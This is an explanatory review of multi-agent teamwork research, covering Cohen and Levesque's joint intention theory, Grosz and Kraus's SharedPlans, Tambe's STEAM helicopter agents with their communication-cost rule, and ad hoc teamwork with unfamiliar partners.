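# Teamwork and Ad Hoc Teamwork in Multi-Agent Systems Research

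## Joint intentions: what makes a group a team (1990–1991)

Multi-agent systems research is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how several agents act in a shared world. An agent is a program, robot or person that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Since about 1990, researchers in this field have asked what makes a group of agents a team and how to build agents that cooperate well. One early answer, the theory of joint intentions, is that the members of a team share a particular kind of commitment. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes presented the theory in *On Acting Together* (1990) at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, and Cohen and Levesque gave a longer account in *Teamwork* (1991), published in the philosophy journal *Noûs*.

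The theory describes agents by their beliefs and goals. A belief is something an agent takes to be true, perhaps wrongly. A goal is something it has chosen to bring about. An agent's goals must be consistent with its beliefs, so an agent cannot keep a goal it believes is impossible.

A group has a mutual belief when everyone believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use an old puzzle to show why the extra levels matter. Alice and Bob are the only children in a group with mud on their foreheads, and no child can see their own. Alice and Bob see each other's mud, so both know that somebody is muddy. But Alice does not know that Bob knows, because for all she can tell, he sees only clean faces. Their father then announces to everyone that at least one child is muddy,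 which Alice and Bob already know, and asks the children whether they are muddy themselves. When Bob cannot say the first time he is asked, Alice can infer that he must see mud on her. She could not have inferred this if the father had told each child privately.

Researchers on these questions meet every year at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). Its sponsor, the IFAAMAS foundation, dates the series to 2002, when three older meetings merged: the Autonomous Agents conference, the International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems, and a workshop on agent theories, architectures and languages. The first AAMAS, in Bologna, drew 546 submissions, according to IFAAMAS's *About the AAMAS Conference*.

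The founding works on teamwork all appeared elsewhere. Besides the two joint intentions papers, they are Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's SharedPlans theory, the rival account (*Artificial Intelligence*, 1996); Milind Tambe's STEAM, the main implementation (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 1997); and the ad hoc teamwork challenge of Peter Stone, Gal Kaminka, Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein (AAAI, 2010). IFAAMAS gives an Influential Paper Award to works at least ten years old. Grosz and Kraus won it in 2007, and Tambe in 2012. Cohen and Levesque were among the first winners, in 2006, but for "Intention is choice with commitment", their 1990 article on the intentions of a single agent. The IFAAMAS list of winners, which runs to 2023, and the later announcements by AAMAS (2024), IFAAMAS (2025) and IFAAMAS (2026) include neither of the joint intentions papers nor the ad hoc teamwork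 challenge.

### Traffic and convoys

Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time and coordinate by following road signs and rules, but nobody would call them a team. Levesque and colleagues build their theory by asking what makes a convoy different.

Suppose driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe that both have this intention. The philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, and separately Grosz and Candace Sidner, had proposed roughly this account of joint intention. It fails once either driver can learn something privately.

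Suppose A realises that he does not know where B lives. He now believes the goal is impossible, so he has to give it up, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away and leaving B puzzled. Or suppose B recognises a street and knows the rest of the way. B's goal is then achieved, and B may pull over to enjoy the scenery without considering how A will interpret it.

Considerate drivers face the same problem, as do drivers who never make such a discovery but think one possible. If A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost and make other plans. If B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. Even if A would stop, B may not realise this and so may not dare to pull over. The same doubt can arise at every deeper level of belief about each other's beliefs. The drivers start with mutual belief about their intentions, but they cannot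 maintain it once either might have learned something privately.

A real convoy survives these misunderstandings. The drivers signal when to start and keep each other in sight. B signals after recognising the way, and until then A assumes that B is still following. Levesque and colleagues want this behaviour to follow from the definition of acting together, so that the drivers need not negotiate each part of it separately.

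### Commitment in a single agent

They start from the individual case. In the formulas below, ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", ◇p "p will be true at some time" and □¬p "p will never be true". BEL and GOAL stand for belief and goal. An agent x has a persistent goal p, relative to a reason q, under this condition:

```
PGOAL x p q  =  (BEL x ¬p)  ∧  (GOAL x ◇p)  ∧
                UNTIL [ (BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q) ]
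                      (GOAL x ◇p)
```

In other words, x believes that p is false now, wants p to become true, and will keep wanting this until x believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that the reason q no longer holds. A driver might have the goal of reaching a pharmacy only because a friend needs medicine (q). If the driver learns that the friend has recovered, the driver may turn back.

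An intention is a persistent goal to perform an action while believing throughout that one is performing it. The belief requirement excludes accidents, so someone who wanders home without noticing has not carried out an intention to go home.

### From one agent to two

The obvious way to extend this to a pair is to treat the pair as one large agent and replace belief with mutual belief (MB). Levesque and colleagues try this first:

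```
JPG x y p q  =  (MB x y ¬p)  ∧  (MG x y p)  ∧
                UNTIL [ (MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q) ]
                      (MG x y p)

MG x y p     =  MB x y [ (GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (GOAL y ◇p) ]
```

JPG stands for joint persistent goal and MG for mutual goal. In this version, both members want p and mutually believe that they do. This continues until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing.

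The authors credit Henry Kautz with finding a flaw in this definition. If x privately discovers that p is impossible, x must drop the goal, which ends the mutual goal. But the definition requires the mutual goal to last until x and y have a mutual belief about p, and they don't have one yet because y doesn't know what x discovered. The condition therefore fails, and by the definition the pair never had a joint persistent goal. This makes the commitment useless, since a later private discovery can cancel it retroactively.

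A single agent does not have this difficulty because it knows when it has stopped believing in a goal, but a team can lose its agreement about a goal without knowing it. Letting members quit whenever mutual belief lapses would not help, because any uncertainty about a partner would then dissolve the team, as happened with the failed convoy.

The repair is to ask less of each member. A member x has a weak goal (WG) towards partner y in any of three conditions:

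```
WG x y p  =  [ ¬(BEL x p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p) ]
          ∨  [ (BEL x p)   ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y p)) ]
          ∨  [ (BEL x □¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇(MB x y □¬p)) ]
```

Either x is still pursuing p, or x believes that p is achieved and wants this to become mutually believed, or x believes that p is impossible and wants that to become mutually believed. The final definition changes only the last line of the failed one:

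```
JPG x y p q  =  (MB x y ¬p)  ∧  (MG x y p)  ∧
                UNTIL [ (MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q) ]
                      (WMG x y p)

WMG x y p    =  MB x y [ (WG x y p) ∧ (WG y x p) ]
```

In a weak mutual goal (WMG), both members begin by wanting p outright. From then on, each can count on the other either to be working on p or to be trying to report that the work is over. *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (Smith and Cohen, 1996) adds a condition to the weak goal that covers a member who learns that the reason, q, no longer holds and wants to make that known.

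### What follows from a joint commitment

Levesque and colleagues prove that two agents with a joint persistent goal each have an individual persistent goal as well. Suppose that one agent, x, believes neither that the goal p is achieved nor that it is impossible. Then the pair cannot mutually believe either, so x still has a weak goal. Two of the three ways to have a weak goal require beliefs that x lacks, so x must want p. This answers the philosopher John Searle's puzzle about where individual commitments come from if a joint intention is not just a sum of individual ones, given that only individuals act.

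They also prove that a private discovery leaves x with a new commitment. When x comes to believe that p is impossible, x drops p and the joint persistent goal ends. The weak goal continues because the pair still has no mutual belief about p. To satisfy it, x must want the impossibility to become mutually believed, and keep wanting this until it happens. The same holds when x discovers that p is achieved. Since agents usually reach mutual belief by communicating, a duty to communicate follows from the definition of the commitment, and designers don't have to add it separately. Levesque and colleagues see the same pattern in contracts, where a party must be able to show the other that the work is done, and where a contract merely to think about something would be odd.

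These results imply that the convoy stays together. When B recognises the way home, B must let A know before leaving, for instance by flashing the headlights. When A makes a strange turn, B may suspect that A is lost, but B keeps following because this suspicion does not amount to believing that the goal is impossible. When B stops with engine trouble, A has had no signal and so remains committed to leading B home. B can safely stop because the drivers mutually believe that each of them is committed in this way.

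In joint intention theory, an agent has two reasons to keep working on a goal even when it suspects that its partner is about to call it off. First, the partner is committed to ending any wasted effort by reporting it. Second, if members quit at every suspicion, the joint project would collapse, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side's cautious choice leaves both worse off. Cohen and Levesque make the same trade-off explicit in their 1991 paper: an agent accepts the overhead of teamwork in return for sharing the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

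### Joint intention

A joint commitment to finish the convoy does not yet oblige the drivers to stay in sight of each other. For that Levesque and colleagues define joint intention (JI), in which the goal is to have done an action a in a shared state of mind:

```
JI x y a q  =  JPG x y p q

where   p   =  DONE x y (m?;a)
and     m   =  UNTIL (DONE x y a) (MB x y (DOING x y a))
```

Here m is the shared state of mind, and "m?;a" means that a happens with m holding at the start. Together, the lines describe a joint persistent goal in which the members do a together and mutually believe, until a is done, that they are doing it. If the drivers lose sight of one another, they may lose that belief, so they have a reason to stay in sight. The need for mutual belief also explains why people moving furniture say "ready" before they lift and murmur "uh-huh" along the way.

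Since both agents are committed to the whole action, each wants the other's part to succeed. An agent will avoid making its partner's part impossible, and may redo its own part if the partner fails. But a joint intention does not commit an agent to doing its own part regardless of what the partner does. For example, someone who has agreed to help lift a piano has no reason to lift one end alone.

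Smith and Cohen later used the theory to define the meaning of messages between software agents. In their account, a request is an attempt to start a team, and the sender takes on a member's obligations before the receiver replies. The receiver's confirmation completes a joint persistent goal, while a refusal releases the sender. Once the task is done, a report of success lets both agents drop the goal, but the team has not fully disbanded until they mutually believe that the task is done.

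In *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, Hoffman (2003) objected that the formal definitions were too far from any working system and added little to the everyday idea of acting together. The first objection has some force, because Levesque and colleagues did not explore how to use their ideas in programs, and Smith and Cohen regard the formulas as a specification that agents need not manipulate themselves. The second seems too harsh, because the failed first definition is close to what most people would say a joint goal is, and its flaw is hard to see until somebody writes the definition down.

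### When mutual belief is out of reach

Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems rest on two simplifications. One is that an agent who judges a goal impossible never changes its mind. This fits poorly with a model whose agents may hold false beliefs, but the problem is limited. Suppose A decides he is lost and then, before telling B, spots a familiar church. The pair has no mutual belief yet that the goal is impossible, so A's weak goal is still in force. Since A no longer thinks the goal impossible, he can satisfy the weak goal only by once again wanting to lead B home. If A remembers the way only after telling B, the commitment has already ended and they need a new one.

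The other simplification, that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief, is harder to defend. Halpern and Moses examine the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals will win only if they attack together, and can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn". A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B will not attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, so A must acknowledge that too. No number of messages is enough. If some number were, the sender of the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived, so the generals could do without that message. Repeating this reasoning eliminates every message, but the generals will not attack if they have not communicated at all.

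From this example they prove a general result about common knowledge, which is like mutual belief except that what is known must be true. If messages may be lost, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. The same is true if every message arrives but the delay has no upper limit. Even a small uncertainty about the delay can prevent common knowledge. If a message without a time stamp takes either no time or exactly ε seconds, each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, and common knowledge needs infinitely many levels.

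Unlike the generals, the drivers need not act at the same instant, so a weaker state that Halpern and Moses define would probably be enough for them, in which everyone eventually learns the news and knows that the others will too. A channel that eventually delivers every message can produce this state, but one that may lose messages permanently cannot guarantee it. Even with such a channel, under suitable assumptions about delivery, the generals can arrange that if one attacks, the other very probably does too.

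B can also believe that A saw a signal without knowing it. Suppose B flashes the headlights and trusts that A saw them. If A did see them and trusts B to assume so, they have mutual belief at every level at once, without any acknowledgement. But B may be wrong. If A missed the signal, B goes home thinking the matter is closed while A turns back to search. In practice, then, a team's robustness is limited by the reliability of its communication channel, or by how well its members judge that reliability.

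The same dependence exists when a team forms, since a joint persistent goal begins with mutual belief that both members want p. Levesque and colleagues accept that there is no joint commitment if either party suspects the other, or merely believes that the other suspects them. People who agree face to face usually avoid this problem, and designers can build shared assumptions into programs before the programs run.

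Levesque and colleagues point to the escape clause q as a way to handle later trouble. The members might agree in advance that q fails if they reach an unresolvable disagreement or if an expiry date passes. The disagreement condition helps little, because the members must still come to believe mutually that they disagree, over the same unreliable channel. An expiry date works better because, as Halpern and Moses observe, when everyone can read a shared clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, without any messages. Two drivers who agreed beforehand to end the convoy at five can both stop then, even if their messages were lost. But the drivers can't learn anything about the goal itself from the clock, so if B's signal is lost at three, A may spend two hours looking for someone who is already at home.

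## SharedPlans and STEAM: from theory to working teams (1990–2002)

SharedPlans, the rival to joint intention theory, starts from two questions that joint intention theory doesn't cover: how team members divide the work and how they agree on a method. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner introduced it in 1990 to explain conversations in which two people plan a task together. They adapted Martha Pollack's account of an individual plan, in which an agent with a plan for an action believes that doing certain steps would amount to doing the action, and that it can do each step. The agent also intends to do each step, and to do the whole action by doing them.

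Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, revised the theory to fill three gaps. The earlier version applied only to tasks that split directly into one-person actions, did not commit partners to each other's success, and did not properly describe a group that knows only part of how to do its task.

### A shared plan for dinner

In their main example, two cooks, Kate and Dan, agree that Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. In SharedPlans, a recipe is the set of steps and constraints by which a group performs an action. Here the steps are making the three dishes, and the constraint is that the kitchen be clean.

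In Grosz and Kraus's SharedPlans theory, only individuals have intentions. "Kate and Dan have a shared plan" is shorthand for a collection of individual intentions and mutual beliefs. The theory does not use what Searle called a "we-intention", a joint intention that cannot be reduced to individual ones. If such an intention belonged to the group, the group would need a mind of its own, and designers would apparently have to build all possible teammates together.

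The theory does need two kinds of intention, though. An agent can intend *to* do only its own actions, and it must believe that it can do them and must work out how. It can also intend *that* something hold, such as a partner's success. For example, Dan intends to make the lasagna, and Kate intends that he be able to make it. Kate need not work out how to make lasagna, but she may not adopt any intention that she believes would conflict with Dan's making it.

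A group has a full SharedPlan to do an action α using recipe R when the following conditions hold (MB again stands for mutual belief). The complete definition also covers steps that the group contracts out.

```
0.  MB: every member intends that the group do α
1.  MB: R is a recipe for α
2.  For each step β in R, there is a member or subgroup G such that
    a.  G has a full plan for β, using a particular recipe
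    b.  MB: there is some recipe with which G can do β,
            and G has a full plan that uses it
    c.  MB: every other member intends that G be able to do β
```

Conditions 2a and 2b differ in who knows the recipe. Kate must have chosen a particular recipe for her appetizer, while Dan only has to believe that she has one that will work. If a subgroup is responsible for a step, it needs its own full SharedPlan, so the definition applies again at each level, down to actions that one agent can carry out directly.

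Condition 2c is needed to prevent some conflicts over resources. Suppose there is only one lasagna pan and Kate thinks of using it for spinach squares. Her intention that she and Dan make dinner allows this, because Dan could make spaghetti instead, but her intention that Dan be able to make the lasagna rules it out.

This protection depends on what Kate knows. If she has not heard that Dan's lasagna needs mushrooms, she may use them all for mushroom puffs. The cooks could avoid such conflicts by telling each other everything, but in a larger team this would take a huge number of messages. Grosz and Kraus therefore let designers choose how much detail teammates share.

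Groups rarely have a full plan until they have done some of the work. Until then they have a partial SharedPlan, in which the recipe may be incomplete, a member may not have worked out their own step, or nobody may have taken on one of the steps. Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without having a recipe, as long as she knows how to find one, for instance by calling her mother. But a group with a partial plan must also have a full plan for completing it. If that second plan could be partial too, the group would need a third plan to complete the second, and so on without end.

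### Help and communication

Grosz and Kraus use axioms to derive helpful behaviour from intending-that. Under one axiom, an agent considers any action it believes would bring about something it intends to hold. If Dan may be unable to cook because he has to pick up his child, Kate will consider picking the child up herself or calling a friend who could. Another axiom covers help that only saves effort. While chopping onions for his sauce, Dan will consider chopping an extra one for Kate if this reduces his own overall effort in getting dinner made. In each case the agent only considers helping, since it may have other commitments.

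Communication follows in the same way. Suppose Kate ruins the appetizer and gives up on it. She still intends that she and Dan make dinner, but she now believes their current plan will not succeed. If she thinks telling Dan would help, she will consider telling him. In joint intention theory she would not need this reasoning, because the duty to inform is part of the commitment.

The duty to inform is firmer than intending-that, but it covers only the news that a goal has ended. Intending-that gives agents reasons to share much more, such as a clash over a pan, but they must work out each time whether a message would help. It also lets them leave without telling their partners. If Kate abandons the dinner, she will tell Dan only if she has some other reason to, such as wanting to cook with him again. Grosz and Kraus count this as flexibility, and observe that people differ in the same way.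 But the first convoy described by Levesque and colleagues broke up because a partner could drive off without a word. For a team whose members depend on each other in danger, the firm duty seems safer.

### The helicopters that waited forever

In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Tambe describes how a series of failures led him to build a program based on both theories. He and his colleagues at the University of Southern California were developing pilot agents for a military training simulator. In a task called Attack, a company of up to eight helicopters flies to a holding point and waits while one or two scouts inspect the battle position ahead.

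The programmers first wrote the coordination by hand, with special plans such as one for a scout to report back when it has finished. This was adequate for two or three pilots. As the companies grew and the missions became more complex, the exercises of 1995 and 1996 produced failures that nobody had anticipated:

- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
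- A commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position.
- One pilot processed its orders before the others and set off without them.
- One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour around it.
- Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, and the company failed to infer that its mission was over.

The programmers could add a plan for each failure, but only after seeing it happen, and they could not easily reuse these plans in another task. Tambe instead gave the agents a general model of teamwork called STEAM (a Shell for TEAMwork), which they could use to work out their own duties to the team.

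STEAM builds teamwork from joint intentions. The agents form one for the whole mission. As in SharedPlans, they also agree on each step, and they form a joint intention for it, because members who shared only the overall intention could pursue it by methods that cancel each other out. If a step belongs to a subteam, only that subteam forms the joint intention, and the other agents track whether the subteam still intends to do its part.

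### Team operators, roles and repair

The pilots already ran on operators, which are small plans with rules for when to start, what to do and when to stop. Tambe added team operators, such as "engage the enemy", that belong to a whole team or subteam. Each agent keeps a record of what it thinks the team mutually believes, and a team operator ends only when that record changes, not when an agent's private belief alone changes.

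So a pilot that spots enemy tanks on the route broadcasts that the current flight plan is over instead of turning away alone, and the company evades the tanks together. The pilot also sends the tanks' position and direction, because the designers have marked these as information the next operator needs. The duty to inform in joint intention theory would not by itself make the pilot send these details.

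To start a team operator, the agents use a request-and-confirm protocol based on Smith and Cohen's account of requests. The leader broadcasts the request, the others confirm in turn, and the leader repeats the request if any answer is late. The operator starts only once everyone has confirmed, so a pilot cannot set off alone. Members cannot negotiate, and anyone who disagrees follows the leader. The protocol also works only if every teammate uses it, which later researchers on ad hoc teamwork saw as a serious limitation.

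Designers can specify how a team operator depends on its members' roles, using three kinds of constraint:

- **AND:** every role is necessary. Waiting for a scouting report requires both scouts and helicopters to wait for them.
- **OR:** one performer is enough. A company can keep fighting while any of its helicopters can.
- **Dependency:** one role requires another. Helicopters in formation all depend on the one in the lead.

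When the agents infer from these constraints that an operator has become impossible, they start a team operator for repair. Each agent looks for a member or subteam that could fill the missing role, and rules out any whose current role is also critical. A suitable replacement announces the change to the team and drops its old role. If there is no replacement, the team abandons the mission together.

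If the orders assign no scouts, for example, another subteam can take over the scouting. When the scout crashed, no repair was possible, but with STEAM the company at least flies home.

### When to send a message

If agents announced the start and end of every team operator, they would send many messages, which could be dangerous in hostile territory. Tambe therefore has each agent compare the expected results of speaking and staying silent. Let B be the team's reward for ending an operator properly, Cc the cost of a message, and τ the probability that teammates do not already know what the message would tell them. If they do not know and the agent stays silent, some agents will stop while others carry on, and this miscoordination has a cost, Cmt.

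```
speak:         B − Cc
stay silent:   (1 − τ) × B  +  τ × (B − Cmt)   =   B − τ × Cmt

speaking is better if   B − Cc > B − τ × Cmt,   that is, if   τ × Cmt > Cc
```

STEAM used only the values low, medium and high, but the rule can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a message costs 5 and the probability τ that the others have missed the news is 0.1. If confusion about reaching a waypoint would cost 20, the expected cost of silence is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the pilot stays silent. If confusion about an enemy tank would cost 200, the expected cost is 20, so the pilot speaks. In fog, τ for the waypoint might rise to 0.5, which would raise the expected cost of silence to 10, and the pilot would report the waypoint too.

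Agents estimate τ partly by assuming that teammates in the same place can see the same things, while designers supply the costs. A similar rule determines whether agents need the request-and-confirm protocol before starting an operator. An agent that is unsure whether an event ends an operator also weighs the nuisance of a false alarm, and may then send a milder message that reports a threat to the operator without ending it.

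Tambe argues that this selectivity need not violate joint intention theory, which commits agents to reaching mutual belief rather than to sending messages. But a pilot who stays silent when τ is 0.1 accepts a one-in-ten chance that a teammate will not find out in time. The theory has no rule for weighing that risk against the drawbacks of sending a message, so staying silent seems to depart from it. The departure is reasonable, since messages over an unreliable radio could not guarantee mutual belief anyway.

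### The 1997 tests

Tambe used STEAM in two domains besides Attack. One was Transport, in which armed escorts protect helicopters carrying troops, and the other was the simulated soccer league of RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition.

| Domain | Largest team | All rules per agent | STEAM rules | Reuse of STEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8 | 1,575 | 283 | first use |
| Transport | 16 | 1,333 | 283 | 100% |
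| RoboCup | 11 | 454 | 110 | 38% |

Transport needed no new coordination or communication rules. Reuse was lower in soccer because players often could not tell when a teammate had failed, for instance during a pass, so they had little use for the rules on role monitoring and repair.

STEAM addressed all nine of the early failures that Tambe lists. The helicopter teams also took part in about ten military exercises, where expert pilots judged them favourably. When the experts later asked for the company to evade enemy vehicles on its route, the programmers had to write the manoeuvre, but for the coordination they only had to add one new condition for ending the flight plan.

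To test the communication rule, Tambe compared three versions of the helicopter teams. "Balanced" agents followed the rule, "cautious" agents always communicated, and "reckless" agents communicated only when the penalty for miscoordination was high. As intended, the balanced agents sent fewer messages when the penalty for sending them rose, and began to report waypoints when visibility was poor.

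The cautious teams also completed their missions, but they sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, or more. With more than six agents in Attack, or seven in Transport, their simulation could not run in real time on the available computer. The reckless company in Attack got stuck on the way to the battle position because no agent sent a necessary message.

In Transport, however, the reckless team completed its mission with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team. When Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late at the meeting point, only the balanced team still performed properly. Its extra messages thus protected it against disruptions but were unnecessary when everything went to plan. The tests could not establish whether the balanced team communicated too much, because there was no optimal policy to compare it with.

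### How close to optimal?

Pynadath and Tambe supplied that comparison in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002), after presenting a shorter version at the first AAMAS conference. They define a team as a set of agents with the same reward. Their model specifies the possible states of the world, what each agent can do, observe and say, and the probabilities that connect these. Mutual belief matters in this model only if it raises the team's expected reward. The model assumes that messages always arrive instantly and correctly.

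They first asked how hard it is to find the best plan for a team. More exactly, they asked how hard it is to determine whether any plan earns at least a given reward within a fixed time. The answer depends on what the agents can observe and whether messages are free:

| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent observes the full state of the world | P-complete | P-complete |
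| Their combined observations reveal the full state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even their combined observations may leave it uncertain | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| They observe nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A computer can solve problems in P in a time that grows only polynomially with their size. Computer scientists believe NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems take much longer, and they have proved that NEXP-complete problems do. Planning is much easier when sending messages carries no penalty, because agents can then report everything they observe and the team can plan like a single agent with many sensors. Otherwise, each agent's plan must allow for all the different things its teammates may have seen.

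These results help to justify approximate rules like STEAM's, since most real teams see only part of their environment and use resources to send messages. They also suggest that improving communication can make planning much easier. Easier planning does not guarantee a better outcome, however. Pynadath and Tambe note that switching off all of a team's sensors would also simplify planning but would probably lower the team's reward.

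Next they compared communication policies in a simulation with two helicopters, an escort and a transport. An enemy radar is somewhere on their route, and the escort can destroy it. Until the transport knows the radar is gone, it must fly low, at half its normal speed. It may see the destruction for itself, or the escort may send a message, which carries a penalty. The sooner the helicopters arrive, the greater the reward. Pynadath and Tambe varied both the message penalty and how easily the transport could see the event, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

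Two of the policies were never telling the transport and always telling it, as in a system Nicholas Jennings built on joint intentions in 1995 to manage an electricity network. Two others used STEAM's rule, one with a low cost of miscoordination and one with a medium cost. The benchmark was a "locally optimal" escort, which calculates exactly, at the moment it destroys the radar, whether telling the transport now is better than never telling it. The table shows how much less expected reward each policy earned than this benchmark.

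| Policy | Mean loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

On average, always telling the transport about the event was no better than never telling it. Always telling it did worst when messages carried a high penalty and the transport would probably see the event anyway. STEAM reduced the mean loss by about half with the medium setting and by about 60% with the low setting.

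STEAM still lost reward because, for any given message cost and visibility, its escort either always sent the message or never did. The locally optimal escort also considers the transport's position. Even a high-cost message can be worth sending if the transport has a long way to fly, but not if it has almost arrived. With the medium setting, the STEAM escort also communicated too often when message costs were high and the transport was unlikely to see the event. Tambe had noticed some needless messages of this kind in 1997 and treated them as an exception, but the new results showed a general tendency.

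The comparison is also evidence against the duty to inform. In many of the settings, an escort following the locally optimal policy sometimes stays silent even though the transport has not seen the radar destroyed. The team then earns a higher reward without mutual belief than it would by communicating to establish it.

A search through all possible policies found an even better one for cases where the transport was likely to see the radar destroyed. The escort waits one step after destroying the radar and watches the transport's progress. If the transport has sped up, it must already know, so the escort sends a message only if the transport is still flying slowly. Nobody had programmed the escort to draw this inference. But the average gain over the locally optimal policy was only 0.011, and the search took more than 150 minutes, while calculating the locally optimal policy took under 5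 seconds.

These figures all come from one small problem with two agents, a single kind of message and exact probabilities, which real teams seldom have. Even the locally optimal calculation takes exponentially more time as the mission gets longer, while STEAM's rule takes the same short time for a mission of any length. But STEAM's performance depends on the costs its designers choose. Pynadath and Tambe left its "high" cost of miscoordination out of the comparison because it did worse than the other two settings. The designers of a new team might not know in advance which setting would do worse.

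## Ad hoc teamwork: cooperating with unfamiliar partners (from 2010)

SharedPlans and STEAM both assume that teammates have prepared to work together, for instance by adopting the same protocol. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) challenged researchers to build a single agent that can work well without this preparation, alongside teammates it has never met, on tasks to which all of them can contribute. Researchers call this problem ad hoc teamwork.

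Suppose a cyclist falls in a park and several strangers run to help. They don't know who has a phone or who is trained in first aid, and they may not share a language. Rescue robots from different countries could face the same problem after an earthquake, and so could a new program that has to work with an old one nobody can change any more.

In these cases the designer controls only one agent. The teammates may use another communication protocol or none, and may not know that they are on a team. The agent therefore can't rely on them to fulfil the duty to inform from joint intention theory. An old program that finds its goal impossible, for example, may stop without telling the others. The agent has to watch its teammates to work out what they can do, what they know and how they will react.

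Stone and colleagues still make the strong assumption that everyone's goals are perfectly aligned. All the strangers in the park want only to help the cyclist. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this a little by allowing teammates to have goals of their own, such as a footballer's bonus for scoring, if these don't conflict with the common task. Neither version covers a teammate who would gain from the team's failure, so an ad hoc agent can treat a strange action as a sign of different skills or habits without considering whether it is hostile.

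### The Evaluate procedure

To compare two candidates for the job, Stone and colleagues propose a procedure called Evaluate. It needs a set of tasks and a pool of possible teammates:

1. Pick a task at random.
2. Draw a random team of two or more agents from the pool, accepting only teams whose expected score reaches a set minimum.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place, run the task and add the team's score to that candidate's total. Do the same with the second candidate.
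5. Repeat many times. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for these tasks and this pool.

Both candidates join the same teammates, taken from a team that was competent before a candidate replaced one of its members. The candidates may know the pool of possible teammates in advance, but not which ones they will get. The pool can be infinite, limited only by a general constraint such as a top speed of two metres per second.

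The result depends heavily on the pool of teammates, so a candidate that wins with one pool may lose with another. The total score also mixes cooperation with individual skill, so a fast robot that ignores its teammates may score higher than a slower one that adapts to them.

### When to teach a teammate

Stone and Kraus (2010), in *To Teach or not to Teach?*, studied a simple case in which the agent knows exactly how its teammate behaves. An old robot that can't be reprogrammed collects cans from two beaches and always returns to the one with the better average so far. A new robot knows the true averages and can also reach a third, better beach. The robots take turns, and each sees how many cans the other collects. The new robot gives up some cans when it visits one of the old robot's beaches, but doing so may improve the old robot's later choices.

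They model this as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. In this version, a teacher and a learner take turns choosing arms, and the teacher goes first. The teacher wants to maximise their combined payoff.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Arm A, which only the teacher can pull, yields 10 on average. Arm B yields 0 or 16 with equal chance, so it averages 8, and arm C always yields 5. The learner has seen B yield 0 once and C yield 5 once, so it will choose C unless the teacher demonstrates B and gets 16, which would raise the learner's average for B to 8.

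```
One round left
  pull A:           10 + 5                     =  15
  demonstrate B:     8 + (½ × 8  +  ½ × 5)     =  14.5

Two rounds left
  pull A twice:     10 + 5 + 10 + 5            =  30
  demonstrate B, then pull A:
      if B pays 16, the later pulls earn   8 + 10 + 8  =  26
      if B pays 0,  the later pulls earn   5 + 10 + 5  =  20
                     8 + (½ × 26  +  ½ × 20)   =  31
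```

With one round left, the lesson loses more reward than it gains, but with two rounds left, the learner can use it twice. Once B has yielded 16, the learner will stay with B even if its own next pull yields 0, because B's average is then still 5.33.

Stone and Kraus prove that the teacher should never demonstrate the worse of the learner's two arms, or an arm that the learner is about to choose anyway. More remaining time does not always favour teaching. If the learner overrates the worse arm because of one lucky payoff, its own next pull may correct the mistake without a demonstration.

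For payoffs with a fixed set of possible values, they give an algorithm that finds the teacher's best choice. Teaching was rarely worthwhile. In one 15-round problem, the teacher did best to pull its own arm in 80,300 of the 81,600 situations the algorithm considered. For payoffs that followed a bell curve, they could calculate the best choice efficiently only for the last round, and none of their three rules of thumb was consistently best.

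*Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) adds the case where both agents choose at the same time and the better-informed one leads the other towards a better joint choice.

### Inferring a teammate's type

With most unfamiliar teammates, the agent must first find out how they behave. A common method gives it a list of teammate types, each a hypothesis about how a teammate chooses its actions. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, describe a version that they first presented at AAMAS in 2013. The agent watches its teammate and updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule:

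```
P(type | actions)  =  P(actions | type) × P(type)
                      ───────────────────────────────────────
                      sum of the same product over all types
```

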